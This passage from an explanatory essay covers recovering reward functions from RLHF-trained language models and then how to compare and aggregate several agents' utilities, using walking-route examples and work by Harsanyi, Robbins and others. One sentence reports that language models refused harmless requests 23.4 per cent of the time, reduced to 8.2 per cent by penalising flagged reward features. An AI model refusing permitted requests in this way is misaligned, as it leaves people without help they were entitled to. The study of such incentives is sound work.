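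When Bou and colleagues retrained a model on their first-round reward, it produced fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds gave fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward. Bou and colleagues attribute the fragments to the ambiguity that remained after one round, but the size of the reward could also have contributed. The true reward measures only toxicity, so a harmless fragment would probably score well under it too, and the KL penalty is what discourages such fragments. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, β, so a reward that is too large can produce nonsense even if it ranks responses correctly.

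Some training software adjusts β automatically to keep the KL divergence near a target, which cancels much of any error in the reward's scale. Successful retraining with such software is therefore good evidence about how the reward ranks responses, but not about its scale. The evidence also covers only the kinds of prompt tested. For unfamiliar inputs, *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) proposes estimating the whole set of plausible rewards and using it to bound the probability of harmful actions.

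### Which conclusions need the size of the reward

The experiments indicate that RLHF moved these models away from toxic text, and retraining shows that the recovered rewards can reproduce much of that change. Neither conclusion depends on knowing the true scale of the rewards.

Beigi and colleagues' method for finding undesirable incentives does not depend on the scale of the recovered reward. It splits the reward into contributions from many features and flags a feature if its average contribution on known bad responses is at least two standard deviations above normal. Doubling the reward doubles both the contribution and the standard deviation, so the method flags the same features. In one test, penalising the flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so it is less useful for finding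 problems that nobody has suspected.

Claims about how strongly a model prefers something require knowing the scale of its reward. Joselowitz and colleagues found an average reward gap between non-toxic and toxic text of 10.0 for the smaller model and 25.7 for the larger one. The two rewards had different minimum margins and have no common unit, so these figures do not show that the larger model's preference is two and a half times as strong. Dividing by the spread of the scores gives gaps of about 1.9 and 2.7 standard deviations. These suggest that the larger model's reward separates the texts better, but they do not measure strength of preference.

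Robustness tests have the same problem. In a toy task, the researchers added random noise to the recovered scores and found that classification held up until the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.25. Multiplying all the scores and the classification threshold by ten would raise that limit to 2.5 without making the reward more accurate.

Even the level of the reward can matter. The reward recovered from one of the poorly trained models averaged about 406 for one class of text and 407 for the other, and it classified no toxic sentences correctly. A threshold of zero would produce that result however the reward ranked the sentences. Comparisons between texts cannot determine the level, so the auditor has to set the threshold using labelled examples.

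## Comparing and adding up the values of several agents

The reward gaps recovered from two language models had no common unit, so they could not show which model had the stronger preference. The same problem arises when an observer infers weights for several people and wants to average them, for instance to choose a walking route for the group. Fixing the norm of the weights is often just a choice of unit when there is one agent, but in a group it determines how much each member counts in the average.

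### What choices between gambles reveal

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what an agent's choices between gambles reveal about the strength of its preferences. Their theorem assumes that the agent can rank all gambles consistently. It also needs two conditions, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states in plain words. Under independence, adding the same chance of a third gamble to two others does not change which of them is better. Under continuity, if one gamble is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and another is worse.

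An agent that meets these conditions has a utility function u and always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Any function a + bu, with b positive, describes the same preferences, and no other function has an expected value that ranks the gambles correctly.

The walker with weights (1/2, 1/2) shows how to construct u. Routes A, B and C are worth 2, 3/2 and 0 to this walker.

1. Give the best route, A, a utility of 1, and the worst, C, a utility of 0.
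2. Find the chance of A, with C otherwise, that the walker considers exactly as good as taking B for certain. Here it is 75 per cent, so B has a utility of 0.75.
3. In any gamble, replace B with its 75 per cent chance of A. By independence, the gamble is as good as before.

Every gamble now reduces to some chance of A, which equals its expected utility, and the walker prefers the higher chance.

The choice of 1 and 0 in the first step was arbitrary. If we multiply the walker's weights by ten, the routes are worth 20, 15 and 0, and the answer in the second step is still 75 per cent. The gambles show that the change from C to B matters three times as much to this walker as the change from B to A, but they don't show how either change compares with another person's.

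In *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, List (2002) describes which comparisons of utility remain meaningful when utilities are rescaled or shifted. If we can rescale and shift each person's utilities separately, no comparison between people remains meaningful. If we must rescale everyone's utilities by the same factor but can add a different constant to each person's, we can still compare gains and losses between people. Ranking options by total utility requires only these comparisons, because the constants change every option's total by the same amount.

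### Three walkers with different concerns

Suppose for now that we know a common scale, on which three walkers, P, Q and R, have the following weights on parks and shops.

| Walker | Common scale | L1 norm of 1 | L2 norm of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Q | (0, 5) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| R | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0.71, 0.71) |

The town can add either one stretch of park, which gives P a gain of 1, or one stretch of shops, which gives Q a gain of 5. After L1 normalisation each gain is 1, so the two options tie even though Q cares more about the shops than P does about the park.

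Suppose P cares only about parks, while R cares about parks just as much and about one other feature equally. After normalisation, R's weight on parks is half of P's under the L1 norm and 0.71 times P's under the L2 norm, so R has less influence over parks when their values are added up. If R cared equally about ten features, its weight on each would be 0.1 under the L1 norm and 0.32 under the L2 norm. The L1 norm works like giving every agent the same number of points to spread over the features.

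The choice of norm can change the decision. Suppose a developer wants to replace one stretch of park with two and a half stretches of shops, and only P and R live nearby. On the common scale, P loses 1 and R gains 1.5, so the plan has a net benefit. P's loss is still 1 under the L1 and L2 norms, but R's gain changes. Under the L1 norm it is 0.75, so the plan fails. Under the L2 norm it is 1.06, so the plan narrowly passes.

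One can defend giving R less say on each feature, since R has a stake in more decisions than P. But P and R would lose equally if a park closed, so a planner who wants to count equal losses equally shouldn't normalise in this way.

### Robbins's objection and Harsanyi's answer

The example assumed a common scale, and many economists deny that one exists. The most influential was Lionel Robbins, in *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). If two observers disagree about which of two goods someone prefers, they can ask the person or watch what the person does. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, Robbins argued, no test can settle it. Asking won't help if A and B both claim more, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation who insists that members of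 a higher caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income, and admitted that we could not refute the claim. He accepted the assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction as a convenient convention, but held that it had no scientific support.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that such comparisons can be mistaken without being meaningless. For example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert will try to work out which friend would enjoy it most. People's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience. If all these causes are included as inputs, a single function V(circumstances, personal characteristics) gives everyone's utility. We know little about V, so we will often be wrong, especially about people whose backgrounds are very different from ours. Harsanyi concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such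 as judging how much others enjoy an esoteric form of abstract art.

This reply assumes that people who are alike in all relevant respects have equally strong preferences. Rossi (2006), in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, objects that the assumption doesn't help to explain anyone's behaviour, because what people do depends on the relative strength of their own preferences, not on how those compare with someone else's. That seems right, but without the assumption, two people with the same bodies and histories could differ in strength of feeling for no reason, which is harder to believe. List takes a middle position, arguing that the evidence doesn't determine comparisons between people, just as the philosopher W. V. Quine thought it doesn't determine how to translate a language. We can still make these comparisons if we assume a fixed link between utility and something observable.

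An observer who sees only choices can't use Harsanyi's answer. An example that Rossi takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey illustrates this. Two children, Adam and Eve, are deciding on lunch. Adam wants clam chowder; he loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve wants tomato soup, but she is only moderately fond of it and can take chowder or leave it. They settle on chowder. An IRL algorithm with a record of each child's separate lunches would learn that they disagree, but not that Adam minds more. To learn that, it would also need data on what they say or how they react to the food.

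One proposal takes a common unit from choices. People can't perceive very small differences, so Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, use the smallest difference a person notices as the unit of utility. Yew-Kwang Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends a similar unit for happiness. In the softmax model with inverse temperature c, an agent picks the better of two options 75 per cent of the time when the gap between them is ln(3)/c, or about 1.1/c. Treating this gap as equally important for everyone amounts to giving everyone the same inverse temperature. An analyst who sets c = 1 for each agent and adds up the fitted weights is therefore already making this comparison. The drawback is that a careful chooser counts for more than a careless one who feels just as strongly.

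### Equal range

If no facts determine a common scale for different people's utilities, we have to choose one by a rule. The best-known rule gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and best option a utility of 1, then adds up everyone's utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) call this *Relative Utilitarianism* and derive it from weakened versions of the economist Kenneth Arrow's axioms. Arrow had proved that no method of combining people's rankings satisfies a few reasonable conditions. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly drop the part of this condition that makes society ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another, and show that relative utilitarianism is the only method that satisfies the weakened axioms.

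Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule more briefly. They start from a theorem Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that the preferences of every individual and of society satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that society prefers one gamble to another whenever someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Then, if people's preferences are varied enough, society's utility is a sum of individual utilities, each multiplied by a positive number that the theorem leaves undetermined.

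To determine the number that multiplies each person's gains and losses, Karni and Weymark measure how strongly someone prefers one gamble to another by the equivalent change in the chance of getting that person's best outcome instead of the worst. They then require impartiality, meaning that society is indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. One person's gain times their number must therefore cancel the other's equal loss times theirs, so the two numbers are equal. The same holds for every pair, so all the numbers are equal.

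This fairness principle treats everyone as having the same capacity for satisfaction. One objection is that people's capacities may differ. Rossi points out that two people can both score an option at 0.5 when one of them cares ten times as much as the other. Karni and Weymark accept that capacities may differ, but reply that the differences should have no moral significance. They cite Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests on ethical principle.

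The economist Amartya Sen and Weymark had also objected that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being at all. If well-being were the square root of such a utility, for example, it would rank every option and gamble in the same order, but adding it up across people could favour a different option. Karni and Weymark again answer with a value judgement, that these utilities are the right measure for social decisions. Their replies make the rule coherent, but they won't persuade someone who thinks Q really has five times as much at stake as P.

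Equal range also makes the result depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose P and Q must walk together, and a new route D opens with ten stretches of park and no shops.

| Route | Parks, shops | Total before D opens | Total after D opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| B | 1, 2 | 0.33 + 1 = 1.33 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 10, 0 | – | 1 + 0 = 1 |

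The pair take A before D opens and B afterwards, although neither has changed their mind about A or B. The new route has stretched P's scale, so the difference between A and B looks smaller on that scale.

Q could also get route B chosen without a new route, by pretending to find A as bad as C, which would lower A's total to 1. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post on rules of this kind, notes that any rule that respects unanimous preferences can be manipulated by lying and depends on irrelevant alternatives, unless it lets one agent dictate the result.

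### Equal variance

Philosophers face the same problem when someone is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to weigh the theories' verdicts. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) propose rescaling each theory's values, or each person's utilities, so that all have the same variance across the options. They defend the rule with a principle of equal say, which holds that theories equally likely to be right should have equal influence on decisions.

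Their main case against equal range concerns Sophie, who can save her family only by lying to a murderer. She has 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony, and 1 per cent confidence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. Equal range makes a lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony under the first, so Sophie must not lie. This would be true even if her confidence in the second theory were only 0.000001 per cent.

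Equal range favours any agent who sorts the options into two groups, good and bad. Suppose one person finds 50 options good and 50 bad, while another finds one wonderful, one terrible and the other 98 equally middling. Equal range gives both people the same gap between best and worst. Under equal variance, that gap is 2 standard deviations for the first person and about 14 for the second. The second person is indifferent between most options but has much more influence when the extreme ones come up.

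One of two formal arguments from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues starts from the idea that an agent that is indifferent between all options has no influence. They therefore measure an agent's say by how far its utilities are from the nearest constant function. With Euclidean distance, that function is the average utility and the distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say means equal standard deviation. With L∞ distance, equal say means equal range, and with L1 distance it means equal average deviation from the median. These norms apply to utilities across options after subtracting the constant, not to feature weights.

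The second argument treats influence like voting power. Giving an agent slightly more weight should improve the expected outcome, as that agent judges it, by the same amount whichever agent it is. Only equal variance provably achieves this consistently. If influence means only the chance of changing the decision, the rule is instead to equalise across agents the average difference in value between two random options.

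Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli had argued that any such rule is arbitrary. Sen pointed out that we could equally set the worst option at 0 and the sum of all the utilities at 1. The reply is that this rule treats mirror-image preferences differently. With ten options, someone who likes one and is indifferent between the rest would get nine times as much influence as someone who dislikes one and is indifferent between the rest. This objection rules out some alternatives, but the case for variance over the remaining ones depends on which distance or measure of influence seems most natural. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, written by someone who worked on the proposal, says that the search for a principled rule failed in a certain sense.

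Variance also depends on how the analyst counts options. On the original three routes, P prefers A to B by 1.60 standard deviations and Q prefers B to A by 1.22, so together they choose A. If the analyst lists A as four trivially different versions, the figures become 1.65 and 1.73, and P and Q choose B. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid this by weighting each option by its prior probability, so that the four versions split the probability of A. People may disagree about those probabilities, but the reply to this objection is that adding up their preferences over gambles already requires a shared set of probabilities.

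They also recommend fixing the scale across all decisions instead of separately for each one. If it is set separately and a decision has only two options, either rule gives one equal vote to everyone who has a preference, which amounts to majority voting. Three people can then choose A over B, B over C and C over A, by two votes to one each time.

A more basic objection to equal say is that some agents have more at stake, and that nobody can be unfair to a theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They think it is still useful for making decisions, because otherwise a theory with enormous stakes would almost always win, however unlikely it was. The fairness argument is stronger for people, though ignoring someone's unusually great need may also be unfair.

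### What averaging normalised weights assumes

If each feature can take any value from 0 to 1 regardless of the others, a unit L1 norm on the weights gives every agent's reward the same range. An agent's reward is highest when every feature with a positive weight is at 1 and every feature with a negative weight is at 0, and lowest when these values are reversed. The difference between the highest and lowest rewards is |w₁| + … + |w_k|, which is the L1 norm. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, a unit L2 norm gives every agent's reward the same variance.

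The walkers' routes don't meet these conditions. Parks vary from 0 to 3 and shops from 0 to 2, so with an L1 norm of one, P's range is 3 and Q's is 2. Recording shops in half-stretches would raise Q's range to 4. An analyst who averages these weights therefore gives one walker more influence than the other because of the choice of features and units.

Features that never vary can also affect an agent's influence. Suppose P has a weight of 2 on the bridge that every route crosses. Normalisation turns the weights (1, 0, 2) into (1/3, 0, 2/3), and P's preference for A over B shrinks from 2 to 2/3. Q's preference for B is worth 1, so the pair now take B. Worse, their route now depends on a weight that can't be inferred from P's choices. Normalising to equal range or equal variance across routes would ignore the bridge.

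Dividing by the L1 norm also gives a walker with weights (0.001, 0) as much influence as P, while a walker with weights of exactly zero has none. As with reward distances that ignore the stakes, this scales a tiny preference up to full size, along with any error in estimating it.

Comparing normalised weights can mislead in a similar way, even without adding them up. P has a normalised weight of 1 on parks and R has 1/2, but on the common scale they care about parks equally. It is safer to compare the exchange rates within each set of weights. R would give up one stretch of park for one stretch of shops, while P would not give up any park for shops.

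Some group decisions don't need a common scale. P, Q and R all prefer A to C, so A has the higher total however we scale their weights. When P and Q disagree about A and B, an analyst can report how the answer depends on the scale. P gains two stretches of park from taking A, and Q loses one stretch of shops, so A has the higher total unless a stretch of shops matters more than twice as much to Q as a stretch of park does to P. On the original scale, a stretch of shops matters five times as much, while under L1 normalisation the two matter equally.
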